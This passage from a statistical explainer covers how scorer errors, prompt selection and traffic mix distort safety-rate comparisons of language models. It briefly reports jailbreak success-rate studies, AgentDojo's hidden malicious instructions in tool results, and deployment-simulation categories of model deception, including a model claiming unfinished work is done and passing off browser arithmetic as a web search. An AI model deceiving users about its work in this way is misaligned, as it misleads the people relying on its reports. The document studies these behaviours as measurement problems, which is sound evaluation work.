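$$0.9 \times 0.000244 + 0.005 \times 0.999756 \approx 0.0052,$$

or 522 per 100,000, which is 21 times too high. Only 22 of those 522 flagged outputs are unsafe. A model that never produced an unsafe output would still get a rate of 500 per 100,000 from this scorer.

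### False positives at low rates

Social media companies face the same problem when they measure how often users see prohibited content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's system, which uses a language model to label a daily sample of posts. If the true rate and the FPR are both 0.1%, about half of the flagged posts are false positives, and with a TPR of 90% the observed rate is 90% higher than the true rate. Missed violations distort the rate less, because a scorer that misses a tenth of them lowers it by at most a tenth. Pinterest therefore writes its labelling instructions mainly to keep false positives down, while requiring a minimum TPR.

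An FPR of 0.5% is far lower than some safety scorers achieve on difficult examples. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four widely used scoring models on 50 unsafe and 50 safe human-labelled responses. The FPRs ranged from 10% to 22% and the TPRs from 50% to 98%.

Those FPRs shouldn't be applied directly to live traffic. An FPR is an average over all the safe outputs in a population, so it depends on what those outputs are. A scorer is less likely to mislabel a recipe as unsafe than a half-hearted refusal to help with a crime. To correct a live rate, an evaluator has to measure the FPR on safe outputs from live traffic.

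### When both conditions have the same error rates

If the scorer has the same TPR and FPR under conditions A and B, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

$$m_B - m_A = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})(r_B - r_A).$$

If a scorer flags unsafe outputs more often than safe ones, the measured difference therefore has the right direction, apart from sampling error, but is too small. The table shows results for the scorer with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.5% on a test and on live traffic. In both, B's true unsafe rate is 1.2 times A's.

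| | A | B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, true rate | 10% | 12% | 2 points | 1.20 |
| Test, observed rate | 9.45% | 11.24% | 1.79 points | 1.19 |
| Live, true rate per 100,000 | 24.4 | 29.3 | 4.9 | 1.20 |
| Live, observed rate per 100,000 | 521.8 | 526.2 | 4.4 | 1.01 |

The difference shrinks by about a tenth in both settings. The ratio hardly changes on the test but falls almost to 1 in live traffic, because the scorer adds about 500 false positives per 100,000 outputs under both conditions. These false positives also make the difference harder to detect. With independent samples, an evaluator would need about 1.8 million live outputs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting this increase with a perfect scorer, and about 43 million with the imperfect one.

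A less accurate scorer shrinks the measured difference between two unsafe-output rates more. With the error rates Eiras and colleagues measured, a true difference of 2 percentage points would appear as 1.7 points with the scoring model WildGuard, but only 0.8 points with ShieldGemma, which missed half of the unsafe responses.

### When the error rates differ

Abbas and colleagues derive the general formula, which, in terms of TPR and FPR, is

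$$m_B - m_A = (\text{TPR}_A - \text{FPR}_A)(r_B - r_A) + (\text{TPR}_B - \text{TPR}_A)\,r_B + (\text{FPR}_B - \text{FPR}_A)(1 - r_B).$$

The terms containing $\text{TPR}_B - \text{TPR}_A$ and $\text{FPR}_B - \text{FPR}_A$ are zero when the scorer has the same error rates under both conditions. Otherwise, they can make equal true rates look different or reverse the direction of a real difference. Suppose the true rate is 10% under A and 12% under B, the TPR is 90% under both, and the FPR is 5% under A and 2% under B. The observed rate is then 13.5% under A and about 12.6% under B, so B looks safer even though it is less safe.

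Rare events also make this worse, because the change in FPR is multiplied by $1 - r_B$, which is then almost 1. If the FPR rose from 0.5% to 0.6% in live traffic and the true rate stayed at 24.4 per 100,000, the observed rate would rise by 100 per 100,000, about four times the true rate.

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make equal attack success rates look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the observed rates are 46% and 60%. It follows that the judge catches 76% of successful attacks on the first system and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, while on the second it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. Both pairs of error rates give 80% accuracy, but the first system has more false negatives and the second has more false positives.

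### Why a scorer's errors can depend on the condition

A scorer's error rates can vary with the style of the outputs. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that a rule-based judge and a GPT-4-based judge both often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful compliance. They also cite evidence that attack success rates fall when the tested model writes longer outputs, plausibly because the judge's errors depend on length. A serving condition that changes the length of replies or the phrasing of refusals could therefore change the score even if the replies are just as safe.

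Simple keyword scorers are especially prone to scoring errors. Abbas and colleagues began with a detector that searched the first 200 characters of each reply for 30 refusal phrases. It missed refusals from one family of models because those refusals used curly apostrophes and the phrase list used straight ones. It also missed refusals that came after a long preamble. If quantization made a model's preambles longer, this detector would count fewer refusals even if the model refused just as often.

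A corrected detector searched the whole reply and recognized both apostrophes. With this detector, measured refusals fell by an average of 4.7 percentage points across the eight models under 4-bit quantization. After adjusting for human labels, Abbas and colleagues estimate that 2.6 of those points became harmful compliance and about 1.0 became replies that were neither refusals nor harmful. The remaining 1.1 points were scoring errors on replies that people would still call refusals. Treating every lost refusal as a harmful answer would overstate the increase in harmful answers by about 80%.

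Eiras and colleagues tested the effect of style directly by having a language model rewrite the responses as stories. Human labels stayed the same, but the share of unsafe responses that HarmBench's scoring model missed rose from 12% to 36%, while the share that Llama Guard missed fell slightly. The test included 50 unsafe responses, so the rise for HarmBench's model represents 12 extra misses, and its exact size is uncertain.

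Smaller changes in style usually have less effect. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, added fixed text before or after 600 otherwise unchanged replies and had eight judges score them. Most judges' verdicts barely changed, and text that altered only the tone flipped at most 2.1% of the more vulnerable judges' verdicts. But 2.1% is as large as many of the differences between serving conditions that evaluators want to measure.

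Some scoring models also favour outputs from their own family. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a Gemini judge rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies safe, while a GPT-4o judge rated 18% of them safe. Both judges rated 40% of Claude 4.5 Opus's replies safe. The check covered only 150 replies. If there were 50 per model, which fits the percentages, the gap is four replies. *Play Favorites* (2025) found, after controlling for quality, that Claude and GPT judges tended to score their own families higher, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of self-preference in its judges, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. This bias is more of a concern when comparing different models than when comparing the same model under two conditions, because a judge that favours the model's family will probably favour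 it under both.

### A comparison that shrank on review

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) checks whether an automatic scorer's errors changed the results of a comparison. Six models answered questions about nonexistent films, cities and scientists, then received different follow-up prompts. The scorer used rules and a language model to label whether each answer made an unsupported claim. These claims aren't necessarily unsafe, but the scoring problem is the same.

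The scorer's labels matched those of a separate language model, used as the reference, on 92% of a balanced sample of 288 answers. But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the six prompt conditions. Each condition had only 48 answers, and the differences in false-positive rate were not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.11).

Crayton therefore had the reference model label answers to the same 300 cases under each of four prompts. One prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge, and a neutral prompt asked it to reconsider. According to the automatic scorer, the confident prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points. Based on the reference labels, the increase was 2.3 points (95% interval −3.2 to 7.8), so the scorer had overstated the effect by 7.0 points (1.3 to 12.8).

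Two other comparisons kept their direction, and one of them hardly changed in size. So a scorer can be adequate for one comparison and misleading for another in the same study. The study's main weakness is that a language model, not people, produced its reference labels. A second reference model also gave 2.3 points, but the two models could share errors.

### Correcting the observed rate

If an evaluator knows the scorer's error rates, she can solve the formula for the true rate:

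$$\hat r = \frac{m - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. It requires the TPR to be higher than the FPR, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. In the live example, the formula corrects 522 per 100,000 to the true rate of 24.4 if the FPR is exactly 0.5%. If the evaluator instead estimates the FPR at 0.45%, the corrected rate is 80 per 100,000, and at 0.55% it is negative.

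She has to learn the error rates from human labels, so their uncertainty belongs in the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an approximate variance for the corrected rate:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r) \approx \frac{1}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}\left[\frac{m(1-m)}{n} + \frac{(1-r)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0} + \frac{r^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1}\right].$$

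Here $n$ is the number of outputs the scorer labels, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of safe and unsafe outputs in a separate set that people label. Dividing by $(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2$ makes the variance very large when the scorer is barely better than chance.

The correction is worthwhile on the test with a true rate of 10%. Suppose the scorer labels 1,000 outputs and people label a separate random sample of 200. The corrected rate then has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 4.2 points using the 200 human labels alone.

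In live traffic, by contrast, estimating the rate from human labels alone takes fewer labels than correcting the scorer's rate. Estimating the rate of 24.4 per 100,000 to within 10 per 100,000 would take about 94,000 labels on a random sample of live outputs. With the scorer, people would have to label about 2.4 million safe outputs just to measure the FPR precisely enough. Lee and colleagues also find cases where human labels alone are better, even at moderate rates. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have a lower variance than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone.

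Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the correction once the estimated FPR reaches about a tenth of the observed rate. In the live example, the estimated FPR is 96% of the observed rate, so the correction is essential but very imprecise.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method uses human labels to correct the scorer's average without estimating the TPR or FPR. In prediction-powered inference, people label a random sample of the outputs, and the estimate is

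$$\hat r = \bar h + \lambda\,(m_{\text{all}} - m_{\text{sample}}),$$

where $\bar h$ is the unsafe fraction according to people, and $m_{\text{sample}}$ and $m_{\text{all}}$ are the scorer's fractions for the sample and for all the outputs. The original method sets $\lambda$ to 1. Suppose people label 10.2% of a sample unsafe, while the scorer gives 9.6% for the sample and 9.45% overall. The estimate is 10.2 + 9.45 − 9.6 = 10.05%.

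A refinement called PPI++ chooses $\lambda$ to minimize the variance. When the scorer is poor, $\lambda$ approaches zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. In the live example, the best value is about 0.04, so the scorer contributes almost nothing. The method avoids the unstable division in the Rogan–Gladen formula, but it still needs many human labels when the event is rare.

The human-labelled sample must also represent the population of interest. If the evaluator corrected the live rate using human labels from the harmful-request test, with $\lambda = 1$, she would get 10 + 0.52 − 9.45 = 1.07%, or 44 times the true live rate. The Rogan–Gladen formula would give the right answer if the TPR and FPR were the same on the test and in live traffic. Lee and colleagues recommend it for this reason, but the FPR in particular is likely to differ between harmful and ordinary requests.

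### Corrections in a comparison

An evaluator comparing two models or conditions needs fewer human labels if she estimates one TPR and one FPR and uses them for both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can give badly wrong estimates of the difference. The table gives estimates of Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's on biology questions, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

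| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's uncorrected scores ranked Gemma and Qwen in the wrong order, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the error much larger. The judge's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, which is close to guessing, and by 0.38 on Qwen's, so one set of error rates couldn't describe both models. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections for each model gave an interval too wide to be useful. The PPI++ estimate of the difference had the right sign, but its interval excluded the true value.

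This was the worse of Fiedler's two main cases. On mathematics questions, where the judges were more accurate and the models almost tied, the PPI++ estimates missed the true difference by at most 1.2 points. Fiedler recommends that evaluators report the judge's TPR, FPR and TPR minus FPR for each model, with intervals, and make weaker claims when these figures are poor or differ between models. Checking both models requires a set of human labels for each, so evaluators lose much of the labelling work they would save by using one correction for both.

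Two conditions of one model probably produce more similar outputs than two different models do, so it is more plausible that a scorer has the same error rates on both, but this still needs checking. For example, the increase in harmful compliance that Abbas and colleagues estimate would disappear if replies with the same automated label were 2.6 points less likely to be harmful after quantization than before. The estimated change in that likelihood, based on their 51 relevant human labels, is +4.9 points, with an interval of −23.1 to 31.0, so a 2.6-point drop remains possible.

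### Blinding and manual review

Without collecting additional labels, the evaluator can blind the scorer by removing any sign of which condition produced an output and presenting outputs from A and B in random order. This prevents an expectation that compression causes harm from biasing human or model scores against the compressed version. Blinding doesn't remove errors that arise from the text itself, such as a bias against long answers.

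A paired comparison also lets the evaluator concentrate human labels on the pairs most likely to change the result. In the earlier test of 1,000 prompts, 50 pairs of outputs had different labels under A and B. Checking all 50 takes 100 human labels and identifies the false flips. But some of the other 950 pairs may contain real flips that the scorer missed, perhaps because it labelled both a refusal and a subtly harmful answer safe. If reviewers check a random 300 of those pairs and find no missed flips, the rate of missed flips could still be as high as about 1% by the rule of three, or nine or ten among the 950. The original test had only 20 more flips towards unsafe than towards safe, so nine or ten missed flips towards safe could halve the difference. Pairs with identical text need no review, so reviewers have far fewer pairs to check if B changes few outputs.

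Labelling every output under both conditions avoids the guesswork but takes more effort. Crayton's comparison of 300 cases under four prompts, with two raters, took 2,400 ratings.

Human labels also contain errors. In the study by Abbas and colleagues, two annotators sorted replies into four classes. Before they resolved their differences, their agreement was only 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When careful readers disagree this often, researchers may need to clarify the safety rule before more labels will help.

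## When does a comparison on a fixed prompt set mislead?

Even with a perfect scorer and thousands of prompts, a comparison can make the less safe serving condition look safer. Under condition A, the chatbot in the earlier example produces 24.4 unsafe outputs per 100,000 requests in live traffic. Suppose condition B raises the unsafe rate on harmful requests from 10% to 12% but lowers the rate on benign requests from 0.01% to 0.005%.

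| Kind of request | Share of traffic | Unsafe rate, A | Unsafe rate, B | Per 100,000 requests, A | Per 100,000 requests, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 99% | 0.01% | 0.005% | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| Borderline | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Harmful | 0.1% | 10% | 12% | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| All | 100% | | | 24.4 | 21.5 |

In a test of harmful requests, A's unsafe-output rate is two percentage points lower than B's, and more prompts of the same kind would only make that result look more certain. In live traffic B is safer, by about 3 unsafe outputs per 100,000 requests, because it does better on benign requests, which are 990 times as common as harmful ones. The evaluator could have inferred from the test which is safer in live traffic only if B had changed the unsafe-output rate in the same direction for every kind of request.

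Adding benign prompts to the test doesn't help if the evaluator then reports one overall rate. With equal numbers of benign and harmful prompts, the overall rate is 5.0% under A and 6.0% under B, so the test still favours A. She should report each kind separately and calculate the live difference for every traffic mix she considers plausible. With $w_H$ and $w_N$ as the harmful and benign shares, the difference here is

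$$r_B - r_A = 0.02\,w_H - 0.00005\,w_N .$$

If borderline requests stay at 0.9% of traffic, B is safer when the harmful share is below about 0.25%, and A is safer above that. An evaluator who thinks the harmful share is between 0.05% and 0.3% would find that B produces anywhere from 4.0 fewer to 1.1 more unsafe outputs per 100,000 than A. The formula is linear, so she only has to calculate the difference at the lowest and highest shares. Since the range includes zero, she can't say which condition is safer without better information about the traffic.

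*BenchScope* (2026) applies a similar check to a leaderboard based on six ability tests. It draws 10,000 random sets of weights for the tests, and when the weights change moderately, a different model ranks first 19% of the time. The leaderboard has well over a thousand models and probably many near-ties, so the order of two serving conditions may not reverse as often.

Measuring the benign rates is the harder part of the check. Detecting a fall from 0.01% to 0.005% with 80% probability would take about 160,000 benign prompts in a paired test if B only removed failures, and about 470,000 if it also added new ones. An evaluator who can't run that many can still report how far the benign rate would have to fall to cancel the harm she measured.

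A reversal can also arise within the test if the two conditions are tested on different prompts. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, describe one in data from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the results an AI agent receives from its tools. One defence appeared to raise the rate of harm to 41.7%, but the runs with defences covered only one family of attacks, while the undefended runs covered all fifteen. When they compared runs on that family alone, every defence reduced harm, and the strongest cut GPT-4o's rate from 47.7% to 6.8%.

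### Users who change their requests

The calculation so far assumes that users send the same requests under both conditions. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows how a comparison can reverse when they don't. In its example, two models draft emails for 100 users each, starting with a routine message. Both write a usable draft 90% of the time, but the new model's drafts are more often excellent, which encourages its users to make harder requests. In the second round, the new model receives 80 difficult requests and 10 routine ones, while the old model receives 10 difficult and 80 routine.

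The new model does as well as the old one on routine requests and much better on difficult ones, where it succeeds 70% of the time instead of 30%. Yet in the second round it succeeds only 72% of the time, compared with 83% for the old model. A test that gave both models the same mix of requests would favour the new model, while a live experiment that assigned users to models at random (an A/B test) would favour the old one. Li shows that larger samples don't resolve the disagreement, because the two methods estimate different quantities.

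The same thing could happen with refusals. Suppose B lowers the unsafe rate on harmful requests from 10% to 8%, but users whom it refuses reword their requests and try again, which raises the harmful share of traffic from 0.1% to 0.15%. Harmful requests then produce 12 unsafe outputs per 100,000 total requests instead of 10. Li splits such a difference into an effect on common traffic and an effect of the change in traffic. In the notation used here,

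$$r_B - r_A = \sum_k w_{A,k}\,(r_{B,k} - r_{A,k}) + \sum_k (w_{B,k} - w_{A,k})\,r_{B,k} .$$

For the refusal example, the first sum is −2 per 100,000 and the second is about +4. The second sum can't exceed, in magnitude, the share of traffic that moves between kinds times the gap between B's highest and lowest rates. If the first sum is larger in magnitude than that limit, the test and the live experiment must agree on which condition is safer. Li suggests that operators estimate the size of the shift from past deployments before deciding whether a fixed prompt set is enough. A company with traffic records can do this, but an outside evaluator would have to guess.

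### Rates that measure different things

Two rates can have the same name but estimate different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues set out two requirements for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities the rates are meant to measure are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each reported rate measures its quantity accurately.

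Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method collected 392 responses to each harmful prompt, eight from each of 49 decoding settings, and succeeded if the most promising response was unsafe. The second method collected only one response per prompt. If each response has even a 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe response in 392 is about 98%.

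Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. The gap between 89% and 31% therefore doesn't show which method makes an individual response more likely to be unsafe.

They also tested two Llama 2 models on 100 prompts, with 49 responses to each prompt at each decoding setting. The unsafe rate for single responses stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings. The share of prompts with at least one unsafe response in 49 rose as the settings became more random, because prompts that had almost never produced an unsafe response now had a small chance of producing one on each attempt. In another test, they repeated 160 unmodified prompts 50 times each at a very random setting and got at least one unsafe response to 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaking methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same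 model, though with a different judge.

Two serving conditions can also have the same unsafe rate per response but differ under repeated attempts. Suppose that under A, 20 of 100 prompts always produce an unsafe output and the rest never do, while under B every prompt does so 20% of the time. Both conditions have an unsafe rate of 20% per response. With ten attempts at each prompt, however, an attacker succeeds on 20% of prompts under A and 89% under B. The rate per response is relevant for users who ask once, while the rate over ten attempts better reflects the risk from a persistent attacker.

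Before comparing two rates, an evaluator should write down what each is meant to measure, including the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them. If she also keeps every output, she or others can later recalculate both rates on the same basis. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments partly because existing records weren't detailed enough for this.

### Prompts that break no rule

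Poorly chosen prompts can make a measurement invalid, as can a poor scorer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, ten for each of 16 categories of prohibited use. Models had complied with 31% to 52% of the prompts without any jailbreak, and with 80% to 94% in some categories, partly because many of the prompts were harmless. Prompts in the adult-content category asked for tips on using dating apps and explanations of how subscription websites work.

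They then checked the ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy. Fully complying with one prompt would clearly have broken the policy, while complying with two others clearly would not have. The other seven were borderline, often because they asked whether the model could do something rather than asking it to do it. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category as evidence that models were vulnerable.

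Harmless prompts in the test set change the difference between two conditions only if the conditions comply with them at different rates. Suppose 200 of 1,000 prompts are harmless, and condition A complies with 60% of them while condition B complies with 75%. Both comply with 10% of the 800 harmful prompts. Counting all compliance as unsafe gives an unsafe rate of 20% for A and 23% for B, so B looks less safe when it is only more helpful. Similarly, a compressed model that refuses more prompts of every kind would look safer than it is.

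People who know the safety rule can prevent this by reading every prompt before the test and asking whether full compliance would break the rule. After a paired test, they can start with the prompts whose labels flipped, without knowing which way each one flipped.

### Prompts chosen because a model failed

Evaluators often keep the prompts on which an earlier model failed, which gives its successor an unfair advantage. Part of the advantage comes from regression to the mean. If some of the failures happened by chance, the earlier model itself would fail less often on a second run of the same prompts.

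Suppose model A always fails on 500 prompts in a pool of 100,000, fails 1% of the time on another 50,000, and never fails on the rest. One run produces about 1,000 failures, half of them persistent and half due to chance, and an evaluator keeps those prompts as her test. If she runs A again, it fails on about 505 of the 1,000. Model B is equally safe on the whole pool and also fails 1% of the time on the same 50,000 prompts, but its 500 persistent failures are on prompts that A always handles safely. Those prompts aren't in the test, so B fails on only about five of the 1,000. Running A again corrects for its bad luck in the first run, but the comparison is still biased against A because the test was built from A's failures.

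Chance failures are common enough to matter. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that testing each prompt only once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of combinations of prompt and model had no failures in three attempts, but three attempts were too few to distinguish prompts that fail occasionally from those that never fail.

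Greedy decoding makes the problem worse for a comparison of serving conditions. If A repeats its earlier answers exactly, it fails on every prompt in the test, so any change in safety under B must be from unsafe to safe. B therefore can't look worse than A, even if it gives more unsafe answers to prompts outside the test.

OpenAI uses a test of this type called Challenging Prompts. According to Williams and colleagues, it contains prompts from live traffic that had previously led to misbehaviour. Comparisons on these prompts predicted the direction of sizeable changes in live rates only 54% of the time, though the study doesn't show how much of this low accuracy is due to how the prompts were selected.

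Researchers found similar problems in earlier tests of language understanding. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that keeping only the examples a model fails can remove every example of a skill that model has mastered, so the test can't show whether another model lacks the skill. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered four datasets by removing examples that were easy for a chosen model, then tested 18 models. As the filtering models became stronger, the rankings of the tested models varied widely and at random. The filtering also kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators disagreed.

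A safety test built from a model's failures could likewise collect harmless prompts. Suppose 5% of candidate prompts are harmless, and the model complies with 90% of those but only 5% of the harmful ones. If the evaluator keeps every prompt the model complies with, nearly half of the test will be harmless.

The best protection is to choose prompts without looking at either system's outputs. If failures are too rare for that, the evaluator can collect prompts that cause failures in either system, then run both systems again on the combined set. When comparing two conditions of one model, she could also use prompts that caused failures in an unrelated model.

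### The best of many conditions

Reporting the best of several tested conditions can also make that condition look safer than it is. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 serving conditions, each on its own 1,000 prompts, and all have a true unsafe rate of 10%. By chance, the lowest observed rate will be about 8.2% on average. If all 20 conditions share the same prompts and their labels have the correlation of 0.75 from the earlier paired example, the condition with the lowest observed rate will still look about 0.9 percentage points better than the average condition.

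Bhatti and Vaddina measured the effect of this kind of selection in a study of safety routers, which send each request to one of several models. Researchers usually judge a router against the best single model, and some choose that model using the same data they score it on. On 393 harmful requests, Bhatti and Vaddina compared the rate of harmful responses from a model chosen this way with the rate from a model chosen on separate data. When they split the requests at random, the model chosen on the scoring data looked better by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points, depending on how many models were available. When the scoring data contained request categories absent from the separate data, the gap was 4.5 to 11.3 points.

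Luck explains only part of the larger gap, since the best model for one category of request may not be the best for another. The gap's size is uncertain. With all 44 models available, it fell from 11.3 to 1.2 points when Bhatti and Vaddina used one of the two published judges instead of combining both judges' labels, and only three of seven safety datasets met the criterion they had set in advance. But the gap can't be negative, because the model with the lowest rate on the scoring data can't do worse there than a model chosen on other data.

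An evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the condition on one set of prompts and measuring its advantage on another. The second set should include some of the kinds of request that she expects in live traffic but didn't use when choosing. She can also estimate the winner's luck by resampling the test, as *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) does for model leaderboards. On five versions of a software-engineering benchmark, its score adjustments differed by at most 0.27 points between resampling all the tasks together and resampling each source separately. But resampling can't show how the winner would do on kinds of request missing from the test.

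### When a test finds no difference

A test may fail to find a difference because there isn't one or because the test is too small. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test would detect with a given probability, usually 80%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates it as 2.8 standard errors, which is the sum of 1.96 for the usual significance threshold and 0.84 for the 80% probability.

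Suppose B changes the response labels for 50 of 1,000 harmful prompts in a paired test, 26 from safe to unsafe and 24 from unsafe to safe. B's unsafe rate is then 0.2 percentage points higher, a difference that is far from statistically significant. The standard error is about 0.71 points, which gives a 95% interval of −1.2 to 1.6 points and a minimum detectable effect of 2.0 points.

Suppose the service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 0.1% are harmful. If the test's interval applies to those 100,000 harmful requests, B could be causing up to 1,600 extra unsafe outputs a day (more than 580,000 a year) or preventing up to 1,200 a day. Similarly, Kadadekar notes that effects too small for his test of mixed batches to detect could still matter in very high-volume deployments.

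Near-duplicate prompts raise the minimum detectable effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports one null result based on 195 measurements from only 75 prompts. It therefore notes that the smallest detectable effect between prompts is materially larger than the figure it calculates from the 195 measurements.

To show that two conditions are nearly the same, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. She sets a margin in advance, such as two percentage points, and tests whether the difference is both above −2 and below +2. The conditions pass if the 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. In the example, that interval runs from −1.0 to 1.4, so the result supports equivalence within two points but not within one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* warns that a margin chosen after seeing the data shows only which effects the test ruled out, and those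 effects may be so large that ruling them out isn't useful.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of prompts in a paired equivalence test. If $p_d$ is the share of prompts whose labels differ and $m$ is the margin, then

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,p_d}{m^2} .$$

Singh describes this as the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero. But the test has to rule out a difference larger than the margin in both directions, so the chance is only 60%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives the intended 80% and raises the number of prompts needed by about 39% in every case. With that correction and 5% of labels flipping, an evaluator needs about 1,070 prompts for a margin of two points and 4,280 for a margin of one point. If the operator of the large service will accept no more than 100 extra unsafe outputs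 a day, the margin is 0.1 points and the test needs about 428,000 prompts. All of these numbers would be higher if the true difference were not zero.

Published claims that compression leaves a model essentially unchanged rarely come with such a test. Singh audited 16 of these claims from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation. None had a numerical margin declared in advance or individual outputs released for the tasks in question, so readers can't check them. The audit concerned general performance and doesn't show that the claims are false.

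### Two conditions of one model

Most of these faults get worse the more the two systems differ. Two separately trained models can have different weaknesses, so a test built from one model's failures may miss most of the other's. The models are also more likely to differ in how they treat harmless requests and in how users respond to them. Two serving conditions of the same model share most of their persistent failures and usually go through the same test with the same number of attempts, so a comparison between them is less prone to these faults.

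A comparison on a fixed prompt set can mislead when scoring errors produce false flips, as they did in Kadadekar's first batching study. A serving condition can also change a model's behaviour a great deal even when the weights stay the same. For example, a new system prompt might make the model more cautious with one kind of request and less with another, and users might notice and adapt.

When two conditions are similar, the difference between them may also be too small to establish which is better. Singh compared GPTQ and AWQ copies of the same models, all quantized to 4 bits. Singh gave both methods the same sample text and repeated the comparison with five different draws of that text. Changing the draw reversed which method scored higher in five of eight combinations of model and test. In the most extreme combination, a test of mathematics problems, average accuracy differed by only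 0.58 percentage points, although 9.1% of answers were right only with GPTQ and 8.5% only with AWQ.

These tests measured ability, and nobody has established how often safety rankings reverse in this way. If they reverse as often, comparing one copy from each method won't show which method is generally safer. An operator choosing between two finished copies can still compare them directly, but a developer choosing a method should test several copies made with each.

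## Does replaying real conversations predict rates after release?

An evaluator can avoid many of the problems of a fixed prompt set by using prompts from real users. OpenAI does this with a method it calls deployment simulation, which removes a reply from each of a set of past ChatGPT conversations and has an unreleased model write a new one. Because the conversations are a random sample of recent traffic, the unsafe fraction of the new replies is a forecast of the live rate and needs no reweighting. Williams and colleagues compared such forecasts with the rates that OpenAI measured after release. Most forecasts were fairly close, but for the newest model in the study they were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

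### How the simulation works

The researchers sample user messages at random from recent conversations with a deployed model, Y. They discard everything after each sampled message, and the candidate model, X, writes the next reply in an environment that resembles ChatGPT. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a fixed scorer counts the kinds the researchers already track. After X's release, they run the same scorer on its live replies and compare the two rates.

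Williams and colleagues write $r(X \to Y)$ for model X's rate on conversations that users had with model Y, and $r(X)$ for X's live rate. Using $r(X \to Y)$ to forecast $r(X)$ assumes that users will send X the same mix of conversations as they sent Y, and that X behaves in the simulation as it does in ChatGPT. X writes only one reply per conversation, so any earlier replies come from Y, and the simulation leaves out how users would respond to X. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

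The study uses about 1.3 million conversations. Roughly 700,000 are with GPT-5.4, from two weeks in March 2026. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 account for about 200,000 each, the earliest from August 2025. All four are "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. The study excludes business, API and Codex traffic, temporary chats, OpenAI employees' conversations and any conversation with a file attached. It therefore provides little evidence about how often a model misbehaves when someone uploads a document.

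Eleven of the 20 tracked categories cover disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. GPT-5 Thinking scored both the simulated and the live replies, so a scoring error that is equally common in both doesn't show up as a forecasting error. A good match therefore means the simulation predicted the rate GPT-5 Thinking measured, which may differ from the true rate. Many of these rates are around 10 per 100,000, low enough for a few false positives to matter.

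### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecast and live rates for each category in each of three releases, giving 60 pairs. The correlation between them is 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error is a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a live rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors are roughly ten times as big.

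The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was in calculator hacking, where the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but presents this as a web search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues say that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

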